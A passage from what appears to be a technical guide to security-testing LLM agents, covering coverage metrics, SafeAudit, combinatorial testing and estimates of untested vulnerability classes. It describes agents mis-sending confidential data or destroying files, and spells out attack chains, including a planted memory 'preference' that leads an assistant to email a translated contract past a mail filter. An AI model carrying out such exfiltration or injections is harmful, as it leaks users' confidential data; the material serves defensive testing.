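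A tool can bring in an attacker's text, carry out the harm, or both. In the example above, web search counts as covered, but every page it returned may have been harmless. Six of the nine tools can return text that an outsider influenced: reading email, editing the calendar (which shows invitations), searching the web, booking travel, translating documents and retrieving notes. If the tests planted hostile text only in emails and notes, they covered two of these six.

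Tool coverage can also make a secure agent look untested. If the agent ignores a planted request to book a trip, it never calls the booking tool, and the trace shows the same tool calls as a run without the attack. The tester therefore has to record which tool each attack targeted, as well as which tools the agent called.

These problems are understandable because AgentAssay is for regression testing, which checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its instructions, tools or model. Bhardwaj notes that the experiments don't cover deliberate manipulation. The measures are useful for security only if the tester adds information about what an attacker can reach.

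Bhardwaj also proposes that suites with higher coverage find more faults, and calls this empirically validated. In the supporting experiments, Bhardwaj ran agents 5,250 times and reported tokens, cost and response time, but not coverage scores or the number of faults found. In a later comparison, the agents' pass rate stayed at 100%, so there were no failures for a better suite to detect. The best evidence on this question comes from ordinary software.

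### What code coverage predicts

Programmers have long measured code coverage, usually as the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 suites by drawing tests at random from those of five large Java programs. They also made thousands of copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and counted how many mutants each suite detected.

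Suites with higher coverage generally detected more errors, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the relationship always weakened. For one program, the rank correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For another, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured the share of all errors that a suite detected (breadth) and the share it detected among errors in code that it ran (depth). Among suites of the same size, coverage generally correlated moderately with breadth and weakly with depth. They therefore recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but not as a target.

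At the same conference, a team led by Rahul Gopinath reported almost the opposite. Across 250 Java projects, coverage correlated strongly with the detection of such errors, and taking suite size into account didn't improve the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on a reply to both papers. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading, because developers write tests to exercise some behaviour and the number of tests follows from that. Coverage and size rise together, so holding one fixed necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other.

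Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They added tests one at a time, keeping only those that ran new code. On average, selecting tests this way detected faults more often than choosing the same number at random. But the method soon ran out of new code to cover, and removing tests from a suite without reducing its coverage made it substantially less likely to detect the fault.

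Coverage is a poor predictor of bugs after release. One study of 100 open-source Java projects found no significant correlation between coverage and later bugs, according to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019), two kinds of coverage explained only 2.9% and 3.6% of the variation in defects. The tests may still have helped, because developers may test their riskiest code most heavily, which would hide a benefit.

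Even a test suite that runs all of the code can miss errors in it. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), test suites written by language models ran nearly 100% of the code but varied considerably in how many deliberately added errors they caught. The correlation between coverage and errors caught was only 0.11, partly because coverage varied so little.

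The closest parallel to security testing is *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026). In this study, 11 language models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods, using both a faulty and a corrected version of each method. Coverage somewhat indicated whether tests written from the corrected version would catch bugs introduced by later changes, but it did not reliably indicate whether tests written from the faulty version would expose the existing fault.

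A security tester is usually looking for a weakness that is already in the agent. Coverage should be more informative when a developer reruns a good suite after an update, which is also AgentAssay's intended use.

The usefulness of a coverage measure may also depend on what it covers. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measured how much of a written task description the tests exercised, rather than how much code, and found that this predicted fault detection on two coding benchmarks. An agent's security policy is a similar kind of description, which is a reason to check that every rule in it has a test.

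Coverage is therefore strong evidence only when it is low. If the office assistant never translates anything during the tests, they can't measure how it handles a hostile translation. Once it does translate something, coverage gives little indication of how thorough the tests were. Coverage is probably a weaker sign of thorough testing for agents than for Java programs, because the same sequence of tool calls can be safe or harmful depending on the wording that led to it.

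### New situations with the same tools

An agent can also fail in a new way while using tools that the tests have already exercised. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, present SafeAudit, a method for finding such failures. It works in five steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the agent's tools and lists sequences of tool calls that a user might set off. For each sequence it names a point where the agent could go wrong.
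2. The model turns each sequence into concrete test cases with different users, business settings and degrees of freedom for the agent.
3. A model reads every case in an existing safety benchmark and writes a rule that would prevent the failure, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". A selection procedure and a human reviewer reduce these to between seven and 20 rules for each environment (a simulated setting with its own tools, such as email or an online shop).
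4. The agent receives the rules and attempts the new cases.
5. A judge model decides which cases are still unsafe. Their share of all the new cases is the uncovered rate.

In one example, a user asks an email agent to forward the quarter's financial results to "the billing head". The agent searches the contacts and gets two matches, an outside contractor and an employee. It picks the first and sends confidential figures to the contractor. A benchmark might test searching contacts and sending email but contain no case in which the search returns two plausible people.

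A case counts as new only if preventing it takes a rule that the benchmark didn't supply. This avoids having to decide whether two differently worded cases are "the same".

Chen, Yan and colleagues applied the method to four environments from each of three benchmarks. They generated 500 cases per environment, 20 for each of 25 sequences, and the same number with two other methods, DirectGen and SIRAJ. DirectGen asks a model for ways the agent might fail. SIRAJ starts from a fixed list of risk categories, which is closest to working from a list of vulnerability classes. The table averages their results for three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

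| Benchmark | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| ToolSafety | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| All three | 13% | 22% | 31% |

On average, more than 20% of cases remained unsafe, but none of the AgentHarm environments reached 20%. SafeAudit usually did best, although SIRAJ had a higher uncovered rate in five of the 36 comparisons.

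The comparison is also somewhat unfair. SafeAudit's instructions tell its generator to discard failures that simple rules would block, while DirectGen's instructions contain nothing similar. So part of SafeAudit's lead could come from this instruction rather than from listing tool sequences.

Chen, Yan and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns. But the rate is a share of the cases that one generator produced, and nobody knows how many unsafe patterns exist. The rate also depends heavily on the agent. In a further test on five environments with models from 2025, it averaged 9% for GPT-5 and 39% for Qwen3-32B. A case that remains unsafe shows a gap in the benchmark only if the benchmark supplied no suitable rule, but the agent may instead have had one and ignored it.

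The judge is a small model that misclassifies agent behaviour 8.5% of the time, which is close to GPT-5's uncovered rate. A case counts only if it looks unsafe under every rule, so random errors matter less than this comparison suggests. But a judge that consistently misreads a case would still inflate the result. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, SafeAudit's rate for email fell from 56% to 46% and DirectGen's rose from 32% to 34%, which halved SafeAudit's lead.

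The uncovered rate rose as the generator produced more cases, then levelled off. The plateau may mean only that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases.

Chen, Yan and colleagues study mainly harmless or ambiguous requests that the agent handles badly, though their instructions to the generator allow for manipulated users and messages that imitate trusted suppliers. The uncovered rate is therefore not an attack success rate. To turn a case into a security test, the tester has to ask whether an outsider could cause the situation. In the billing example, a stranger might do this by getting a contact saved under a similar name.

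The developer could apply the same method to the assistant's own test suite. The hostile emails might yield the rule "MUST NOT send a contract because an email asks for it". If the assistant has this rule but still obeys an instruction in a translated document, the developer has found a situation that the email tests didn't cover.

### Joining the traces to the required classes

The traces describe what the assistant did, and the table of required classes describes what attackers might try. To find the gaps, the developer has to combine them:

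1. Label every test run with its class, the entry point of the hostile text, and the tool or other exit that the attack aimed at. Bhardwaj's trace format has no fields for these.
2. For each required class, list the entry points that the attacker can write to and the tools that could do the harm. Cross them, and remove any combination that is impossible, with a reason.
3. Count the confirmed arrivals in each combination.
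4. For each combination with none, use the traces to find out why.
5. Write each gap as a class, an entry point and a tool, and start with the largest expected loss.

An indirect prompt injection meant to leak a contract can reach the assistant through three entry points open to strangers (emails, invitations and web pages). The contract can leave in six ways (through five tools or an image address in the assistant's answer), which makes 18 combinations. If all 280 attacks that arrived were emails asking the assistant to email the contract out, the tests covered one combination, or 6%, while tool coverage was 56%. The image address isn't a tool, so tool coverage could reach 100% without anyone testing it.

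Some of the resulting gaps would look like this:

| Class | Entry point | Tool the attack aims at | What the traces show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Web page | Send email | The assistant searched the web, but every page was harmless |
| Indirect prompt injection | Invitation | Edit calendar | The assistant never opened the calendar |
| Indirect prompt injection | Email | Translate documents | Hostile emails arrived, but none asked for a translation |
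| Memory poisoning | Web page | Store notes | Every false note came from an email |
| Malicious tool server | Translation reply | Send email | The assistant never called the translation server |
| Malicious tool server | Hotel listing | Book travel | The assistant never called the travel server |

Each row needs different work. The web page needs hostile text, the calendar needs a user request that opens it, and the emails need a new goal.

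Showing that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on each of the 17 missing combinations would take about 5,100 failed attempts. Testing five well-chosen combinations would cover every entry point and every exit at least once, and would take about 1,500. The developer would then be assuming that the other 12 behave as those five tests suggest, so any of the 12 that could cause a large loss is worth testing separately.

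This comparison won't properly cover two required classes, excess permissions and ordinary software flaws. Traces don't show what else the mailbox token could open or what an attacker does directly to the database, so the developer has to check both classes separately.

Traces from everyday use can also help find untested parts. Bhardwaj notes that developers can calculate coverage from stored traces without running the agent again. If the employee often asks for translations but the tests never include any, the developer can find this gap with little extra work by comparing the two sets of traces. Everyday traces contain real contracts, however, so the developer has to protect them as carefully as the mailbox.

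After filling the gaps, the developer still needs to know how thoroughly the new tests check the agent. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues got their best results by choosing tests first for coverage and then for their ability to detect deliberate errors. Bhardwaj describes similar errors for agents, such as deleting an instruction or adding misleading text to a tool's description. The office assistant's developer can introduce such errors by switching off protections. Suppose the mail program blocks contracts from leaving the company, and the developer switches off that block in a test copy. If the module still records no breach, none of its attacks got far enough to test the block.

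## Attacks that combine several classes

Each module in the office assistant's test suite covers one vulnerability class, but an attacker can exploit several in sequence, and every step before the last can look harmless. A stranger could therefore obtain a contract even if the assistant passes every module, the test attacks reach it, and the oracle works correctly.

### A chain that every module passes

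Suppose the mail program blocks any outgoing message that contains a contract's text. A stranger could still get a contract out in four steps:

1. The stranger emails a routine question about sending documents. The employee lets the assistant answer, and its reply mentions that it has contracts translated and remembers the employee's preferences.
2. A second email remarks that translations should also go to a certain reviewer. The assistant stores this as a preference.
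3. Three weeks later, the employee asks for a translation of a supplier contract. The translation server returns a correct one.
4. The assistant retrieves the preference and emails the translation to the "reviewer", who is the attacker. The mail program lets it through because the wording no longer matches the contract.

| Step | Module that comes closest | Why it records no breach |
|---|---|---|
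| Answering the question | None | The reply contains no contract |
| Storing the preference | Indirect prompt injection | Nothing leaves the company in that conversation |
| Translating the contract | Malicious tool server | The server did its job honestly |
| Emailing the translation | Memory poisoning | Its test conversations ask the assistant to send contracts, never to translate them |

No module runs the whole sequence. A test of it would start with the first email, keep the same memory until the translation, and check everything that leaves the assistant. Its oracle would also need something that translation leaves unchanged, such as an unusual contract number that the tester plants in the document.

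The developer could easily add a translation request to the memory module, but would first have to think of this chain, and a list of classes is little help with that.

Iyer and colleagues' matrix of targets and techniques has a similar gap. Two of its five empty cells need an attack that defeats two defences at once. One is for planted text that makes a model write harmful content, which works only if the model treats the text as an instruction and its safety training also fails. The other is for stealing information through images or sound. Iyer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks leave such cells empty because they test one mechanism at a time. DTap already has an example of the second kind of attack, so testers can build compound attacks when they try to.

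### What Microsoft's red team found

A red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses before real attackers do. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) reports what its AI red team learned from twelve months of testing deployed agents, and adds seven classes to the company's earlier list.

The red team often combined injected content with memory poisoning. Injection was its most reliable entry point, and one successful injection was enough to plant a false memory that the agent kept in later sessions.

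Many of the most damaging attack chains began when the agent revealed its capabilities, such as which tools it had or how its memory worked. Testers often got this information just by asking. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing in a chatbot, but in an agent it helps the attacker plan the next step. A suite that checks only whether contracts were stolen would record the disclosure as a pass.

Gradual escalation also worked well and was hard to detect, because neither the first misleading input nor any later step looked clearly abnormal by itself. Detecting it required analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems didn't do. The red team exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other weakness.

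Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "high" and "very high". Its published account omits the number of agents tested, attempts made and attempts that succeeded, so nobody can calculate a success rate or compare it with next year's. A pattern may also be frequent partly because the testers favored it. Even so, the findings come from agents in real use, while most published evidence on chains comes from simulations.

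*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments for attacks that unfold over many steps. One of its five attack types plants a false memory and exploits it later, which partly fills the gap that Chu found in older benchmarks. Most of the tested agents were vulnerable, and defences designed for a single exchange often failed against these longer attacks.

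*STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) examines chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last seems harmless. In one of its 483 cases, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later deletes all compressed files to save space, which destroys the only copy. A check on each request on its own would find little wrong with deleting old archives, because the harm depends on the earlier calls.

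The attacks in *STAC* got eight agents to take the last step of a chain 91.2% of the time on average. The researchers wrote the earlier steps into the conversation as if the agent had already carried them out, then gave the attacker up to three turns to obtain the last one, so the figure doesn't measure how often a whole chain succeeds. The attacker could also talk to the agent directly and knew its tools and data. Attackers without that knowledge did substantially worse, and a stranger who can only send email would have even less access.

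### How many combinations there are

The office assistant has ten relevant classes. They make 45 pairs:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

The order of the classes in a chain usually matters. For example, an email that plants a false note is a different attack from a false note that changes how the assistant handles a later email. Ten classes give 90 pairs if both orders are counted, and 120 groups of three, or 720 if order matters.

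Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes 300 attempts, all of which must fail. Testing all 90 ordered pairs of classes this way would take 27,000 attempts, and testing all 720 ordered triples would take 216,000. Few developers could run either set of tests. These counts also omit chains that stay within one class, such as a series of emails that each ask for slightly more than the one before.

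### Covering every pair with six tests

Software testers have had a similar problem for decades, and they solve it efficiently with combinatorial testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), gives the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline. Each effect is either on or off, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If a fault depends on only two effects, testers can find it without trying all 1,024, as long as every pair of effects appears in all four settings (both on, both off, and each on without the other) somewhere in the tests.

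Ten factors have 45 pairs with four settings each, or 180 settings in total. A single test covers 45 of them at once, one for each pair. Six well-chosen tests cover all 180:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| 3 | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
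| 4 | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| 6 | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |

Each factor is on in three of the last five tests, and no two factors have the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so any two factors are on together in at least one test. Each group also includes a test that the other lacks, so each factor is on in at least one test where the other is off. Both are off in test 1.

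This table follows a general construction from *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests can handle at most ten factors, and an eleventh factor would need a seventh test. Covering every combination of settings for every three of the ten factors takes twelve tests.

For an agent, the method works best when the factors are settings. The office assistant's developer might vary whether the memory is on, whether the translation server is connected, and whether the assistant runs on its backup model. Running the same attacks in each of six configurations would show whether any pair of settings creates a weakness.

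Pairwise testing works badly when the factors are attacks. Five of the six tests would launch six kinds of attack at once, so a breach wouldn't show which pair caused it. An assistant that noticed one crude attack might also become suspicious and refuse the rest, and pairs would then be marked as covered in the table without having been tested.

### Whether software history applies to agents

Testing pairs is worthwhile only if most failures involve few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 which found that most failures in ordinary software depended on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depended on three or more. NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that involved more than six factors.

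The figures that Kuhn and colleagues collected vary considerably between kinds of software. The table gives the share of failures that involved no more than a given number of factors:

| Factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Up to two | 97% | 76% | 62% |
| Up to three | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| Up to four | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Up to five | – | 99% | 100% |
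| Up to six | – | 100% | – |

Testing every pair of factors would have been nearly enough for the medical devices, but could have missed 38% of the network security failures. Security flaws don't always need more factors, though, and a single factor was enough in 93% of 3,045 reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple failures first, so those that remain may depend on more factors.

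These percentages are weak evidence about an adaptive attacker because they describe failures that people came across or reported, whereas an attacker searches for whatever the developer missed. If pair tests removed 62% of the flaws, a persistent attacker would search for the other 38% and need to find only one. How hard the remaining flaws are to find therefore matters more than what share of them remains.

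The method also requires testers to reduce each factor to a few representative values, and NIST advises using fewer than about ten. This is possible for a setting with two positions, but no short list can represent all the ways to word an email. A model's output also varies between runs, so testing a pair once provides only weak evidence.

Sequences raise a further difficulty, because ten events that can happen in any order have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Kuhn and colleagues point out that two tests put every pair of events in both orders if one test runs the events in any order and the other runs them in reverse. Fourteen tests cover all 720 ordered sequences of three events. They developed the method for problems such as connecting several devices to a laptop, where a tester can usually plug in the second device whether or not the first one worked.

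Later steps in an attack often depend on earlier ones succeeding. If the tester reverses the translation chain, the assistant translates the contract before it has a false preference to follow, so the run tests nothing. Gradual escalation can also take many steps but involve very few factors, as it did against the Clawith assistant.

NIST's history is a reasonable argument for testing pairs of vulnerability classes before triples, but it doesn't justify claiming that an agent that passes every pair test is safe from 90% or 99% of attacks.

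### Testing the steps separately

Bazinska and colleagues suggest splitting a chain into threat snapshots, one for each step. One of their two examples is a conversation that moves towards harmful content over three turns. The other is a trading system in which one agent researches the market and another places orders. An attacker plants text on a web page, the research agent copies it into a report, and the trading agent reads the report and buys a stock. The first snapshot measures whether the text gets into the report, and the second whether such a report triggers an order.

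They propose using the lowest score in the chain as the score of the whole, and call it a lower bound on the risk because other routes to the same harm may exist. That is true of the chance that this particular chain succeeds, but the lowest score isn't that chance. A chain succeeds only if every step does:

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Here each p is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have. Suppose the office assistant discloses its translation service in 80% of replies, stores the false preference in 30% of cases, and later acts on it in 50%. If the attacker tries each step once, the whole chain succeeds 12% of the time, which is less than the 30% rate of its least likely step.

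An attacker who can retry a step is more likely to succeed. Five independent attempts at planting the preference would raise the chance of at least one success from 30% to 83%, and the chance of completing the whole chain to 33%. The lowest score therefore overstates the chain's chance of success in a single run and can understate it when the attacker retries. A developer should multiply the success rates of the steps and state how many attempts each step allows.

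The snapshots take few resources to run and show where a defence would help most. Their main weakness is that each later snapshot starts from a context that the tester wrote and the real agent might never produce. In the trading example, Bazinska and colleagues assume that an attacker who gets one piece of text into the report could get any text in. If the research agent shortens or rewrites what it copies, the attack may fail. The office assistant could also store the false preference in a vaguer form that has no effect, or in a more general form that affects every document.

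Decomposition also covers only chains that somebody has already thought of. Bazinska and colleagues test single steps partly because a model that is weak against them will also be weak against longer attacks. But a model that refuses every attack in a single-step benchmark may still complete a chain, because the steps of the chain can be much more innocuous than those attacks.

### Testing pairs that share a data flow

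Few of the 90 ordered pairs are worth testing, because most have no connection that an attacker could use. The data-flow diagram shows which pairs do. If one attack's result can become the input of another, or give it more power, the developer should consider testing the two together.

The six required classes make 30 ordered pairs. For the office assistant, these six look the most useful:

| First class | What connects them | Second class |
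|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | The assistant stores a line from an email | Memory poisoning |
| Injection in pasted text | It stores a line from a supplier's letter | Memory poisoning |
| Malicious tool server | It stores a "preference" from a hotel listing | Memory poisoning |
| Ordinary software flaws | An intruder writes to the notes database | Memory poisoning |
| Indirect prompt injection | A hijacked request uses the mailbox token | Excess permissions |
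| Memory poisoning | A false note sends extra documents for translation | Malicious tool server |

The memory module already tests the first pair, since it plants its notes by email. Testing the other five at 300 attempts each would take 1,500 attempts, compared with 27,000 for all 90 pairs. Four of the six pairs end in the memory, so a check on what the assistant stores would protect against more than one of them. The tester should still run each pair, because a check on incoming emails wouldn't stop an intruder who writes directly to the database.

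In a pair test, the first attack has to create the starting point for the second. If the tester types the false note into memory by hand, the test is another snapshot and doesn't show whether the first attack could have planted the note. The test must also record how far each run got, as in the memory module.

These tests miss connections that the diagram leaves out, repeated steps within one class, and chains that need three or more classes. Even with the right pair of classes, they would miss the translation chain unless the employee's request in the later conversation happened to involve a translation.

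### Testing the whole system

In an open-ended test, the developer gives skilled testers a goal, such as obtaining a contract, and the same access as a real attacker, then lets them choose their method. Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone won't reveal problems such as gradual contamination of a session, and calls for testing multi-step attacks across complete tasks. Only an open-ended test is likely to find the translation chain before anybody has described it, because the testers can read the assistant's first reply and change their plan.

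The office assistant's testers would need a copy of the whole system, with its real memory, permissions and mail controls, and enough simulated time for a note to take effect weeks later. They should start with only the access a stranger would have. In a second round, they could also get the list of tools. Comparing the rounds would show how much protection depends on attackers not knowing that list.

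Open-ended testing is expensive and hard to repeat. Two teams may find different attack chains in the same agent, and a team that finds none may have lacked time or imagination. A result such as "no contract obtained in two weeks" can't be converted into a success rate, and it provides little evidence about classes the testers never tried. The modules are still needed to test those classes and to check quickly whether an update has made the assistant worse.

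A full record of an expensive test lets the developer reuse the test. Microsoft recommends tracking where each piece of an agent's context came from. With that record, a tester can follow the stranger's remark from the second email into the memory and out again with the translation. The developer can then turn the sequence into a fixed test, vary the wording and the employee's request, and run it after every update.

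A chain that the testers find also belongs in the developer's count of doubts. The translation chain would change the office assistant's score from 0|10 to 0|11. Blocking that reviewer's address wouldn't remove the new doubt, because the attacker could use another address. To remove it, the developer must either stop the assistant from following preferences that strangers planted or make the mail program recognise translated contracts, and the complete sequence must then fail under repeated and varied attempts.

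## Classes that are not yet on the list

Before anyone found the translation chain, the office assistant's developer could have tested all ten relevant classes and reported 100% coverage. The assistant would still have been vulnerable to the chain, because a coverage figure includes only listed classes.

### Filling a fixed list

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes attacks on agents like OpenClaw. These agents keep instructions, memories and installed skills in files and reload them in later sessions. For each attack, the system generates an innocent task, the files and web pages the task needs, and a check on the result. The paper defines nine categories of harm, such as leaking credentials, and twelve strategies for causing them. The first 500 successful attacks covered every category and strategy.

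The 500 attacks covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations of harm and strategy in tests where the agent's files were already poisoned, and more than 65 in tests where the attack had to poison them. This is good evidence that the system spreads its attempts widely. A language model without guidance tends to repeat a few familiar combinations, so Li and colleagues regularly give the generator a tally of earlier attacks and tell it to prioritise the gaps.

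The generator chooses from the nine categories it receives, so it can't report a tenth. Li and colleagues drew these categories from existing catalogues, including OWASP's older top ten for language model applications, and merged those that overlapped. None of the nine covers running up computing costs, although OWASP's list has an entry for it. It might fit under "tool misuse", but nothing in that category's definition would lead the generator to look for it. Li and colleagues also leave attacks through images, and through memory that several agents share, for future work. These gaps would remain even if the system filled all 108 combinations.

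*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) separately scores how many of six threat categories an automated attacker reaches and how much its attacks differ from known ones. The second score can help testers notice unfamiliar attacks, though an unfamiliar attack can still belong to a known class.

An old list can also make a new kind of agent look safe. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo, and at most 1% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that tried to plant instructions in OpenClaw's files succeeded against the same two models in 64.7% and 62.0% of cases, respectively. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Li and colleagues kept only OpenClaw attacks that had already worked with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. But AgentDojo has no such files to poison, so an agent could get a perfect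 score on it and still have this weakness.

### How Microsoft's list aged

Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, first published in April 2025, is one of the few lists that can be compared with what came later. Microsoft's AI red team began with failures from its own tests, asked other teams in the company to vet the list, and interviewed outside developers, according to the company's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In the white paper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues list 27 classes, of which 16 concern security and 11 concern safety, such as biased treatment of users. They state that the list is not exhaustive.

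In June 2026, Microsoft added seven classes, all of which an attacker could exploit:

| Added class | What happens | Main reason for adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool server or prompt template from another party carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | New technology |
| Computer-use visual attack | Tiny text, an off-screen button or an image gives instructions to an agent that operates a screen | New technology |
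| MCP and plugin abuse | A server hides instructions in a tool's description, or overrides how the agent uses another server | New technology, and a refinement of "function compromise" |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully taking it over | Refines "agent compromise" |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent believes it | Refines "agent impersonation" |
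| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps, and no single step triggers a safety control | Extends "memory poisoning" to a single session |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, standing instructions, memory or approval rules | A known chatbot problem that matters more in agents |

The labels in the last column are partly a matter of judgement. Microsoft describes supply chain compromise as novel and visual attacks as having no meaningful precedent in the first version. It says the first version didn't distinguish goal hijacking clearly enough.

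Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision. Open-source agents spread faster than security teams were ready for, and an audit of OpenClaw shortly after its launch in January 2026 found 512 vulnerabilities. MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools, and in 2025 researchers published 99 entries about MCP software in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Agents that operate a screen moved from research into everyday products. Finally, a year of red-team tests on deployed agents confirmed some of the team's predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it hadn't anticipated.

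The first version already included indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and the bypassing of human approval, all of which the red team later exploited often. If Microsoft kept the original 16 security classes, the first version included 16 of the 23 it recognised in June 2026, or 70%. If only the three classes that depend on new technology count as missing, it included 16 of 19, or 84%.

The "new technology" was already known when the first version came out. MCP was available, and Bryan and colleagues advised developers to limit which parts of a screen an agent can use. But people had not yet used and attacked the technology enough to make separate classes seem necessary. Microsoft expects further additions as agents gain large long-term memories, create other agents or act in the physical world.

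### A new attack need not be a new class

Researchers keep publishing new attacks. In the collection compiled by Iyer and colleagues, about 18% of attack mentions (1,173 of 6,366, after corrections) came from papers that presented the attack as their own. The share fell to 15% in late 2024 and rose to 20% in the first half of 2026.

This share partly depends on how often papers cite old attacks. If every paper compared its method with ten known ones instead of five, the share would fall even if researchers invented just as many new attacks. The number of new attacks per paper avoids this problem, and it has stayed between about 1.2 and 1.6 since late 2023. Both measures are approximate because the language model that read the papers missed some lesser-known attacks, and some authors probably presented an old attack under a new name.

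Iyer and colleagues' results don't support their interpretation of the 18%, which is that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy. They filed 94% of the distinct attacks under existing narrow categories and discarded the rest as out of scope or not attacks. They added only two categories after the sorting. They put 40 attacks new to the literature in the catch-all category for altered images.

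That doesn't prove the categories are complete, because the model that did most of the sorting could only choose an existing category or reject the attack. A new class could be hidden among those 40. New attacks were also most common in some of the less studied areas. They made up 34% of mentions in service disruption and 40% in information disclosure, compared with 22% in jailbreaking, though the first two figures are each based on little more than 100 mentions.

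The rule for splitting classes by defence and oracle also works for new attacks. If a stranger hid an instruction in the location field of a calendar invitation, where nobody has put one before, the attack would still belong with the other indirect injections, because the same defence and the same search of outgoing mail apply. If the office assistant were extended to process voicemail, an instruction hidden in the audio could get past any text-only filter, so the developer would need a new class.

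### Estimating how much is missing

Statistics can give a rough idea of how many classes a search has missed. Suppose a company collects 60 confirmed weaknesses in the office assistant and its other agents, and sorts them into 14 classes. Six classes have one finding each, three have two each, and the other five share the remaining 48. The chance that the next finding belongs to a new class is approximately

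P(new class) ≈ f₁ / n = 6 / 60 = 10%

Here n is the number of findings and f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. Six of the company's 60 reports are the only one in their class, so if any of those six were lost, its class would be missing from the other 59. One finding in ten is therefore new compared with all the others, and the next finding should have about the same chance of belonging to a new class.

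This is the Good-Turing estimate, described in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The 10% is a share of findings, not attempts. If the 60 findings took 6,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new class is only about 0.1%. With so few findings, the 10% is also very uncertain. A standard approximation puts its margin of error at about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 20%.

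A second formula, known as Chao1, estimates how many classes remain unseen. It is the formula that AgentAssay borrows to estimate an agent's possible paths. With f₂ for the number of classes seen exactly twice,

unseen classes ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 36 / 6 = 6

A corrected version, which also works when no class has exactly two findings, is

f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 30 / 8 ≈ 4

So at least four to six classes are probably missing, for a total of at least 18 to 20. Both versions estimate a minimum, because any number of classes could be too rare to appear in a sample of 60.

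The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which counts the distinct meanings among a language model's answers, gives a simpler formula that divides the number of classes seen by the estimated share of findings they account for. In the example, this gives 14 / 0.9, or 15.6, which suggests that only one or two classes are missing. But the formula works best when all classes are about equally common, and here they clearly aren't.

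A developer deciding whether to pay for more testing will want to know how many new classes it is likely to find. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much anyone could discover from how much a further search will discover. The second question goes back to a naturalist who had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would yield. If r is the size of the next search relative to the last, the expected number of new classes is approximately

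r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − …

Here f₃ is the number of classes seen three times, and so on. For another 30 findings, r is 0.5, and the first two terms give 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. In this example, the remaining terms change the result by less than one. The company can therefore expect two or three new classes in the next 30 findings if the testers keep searching in the same way. The formula becomes unreliable when the next search is much larger than the last.

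### From butterflies to software

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods into software testing by applying them to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. Böhme compares each input to a trapped animal, whose species is whatever the input reveals, such as a path through the code or a type of crash.

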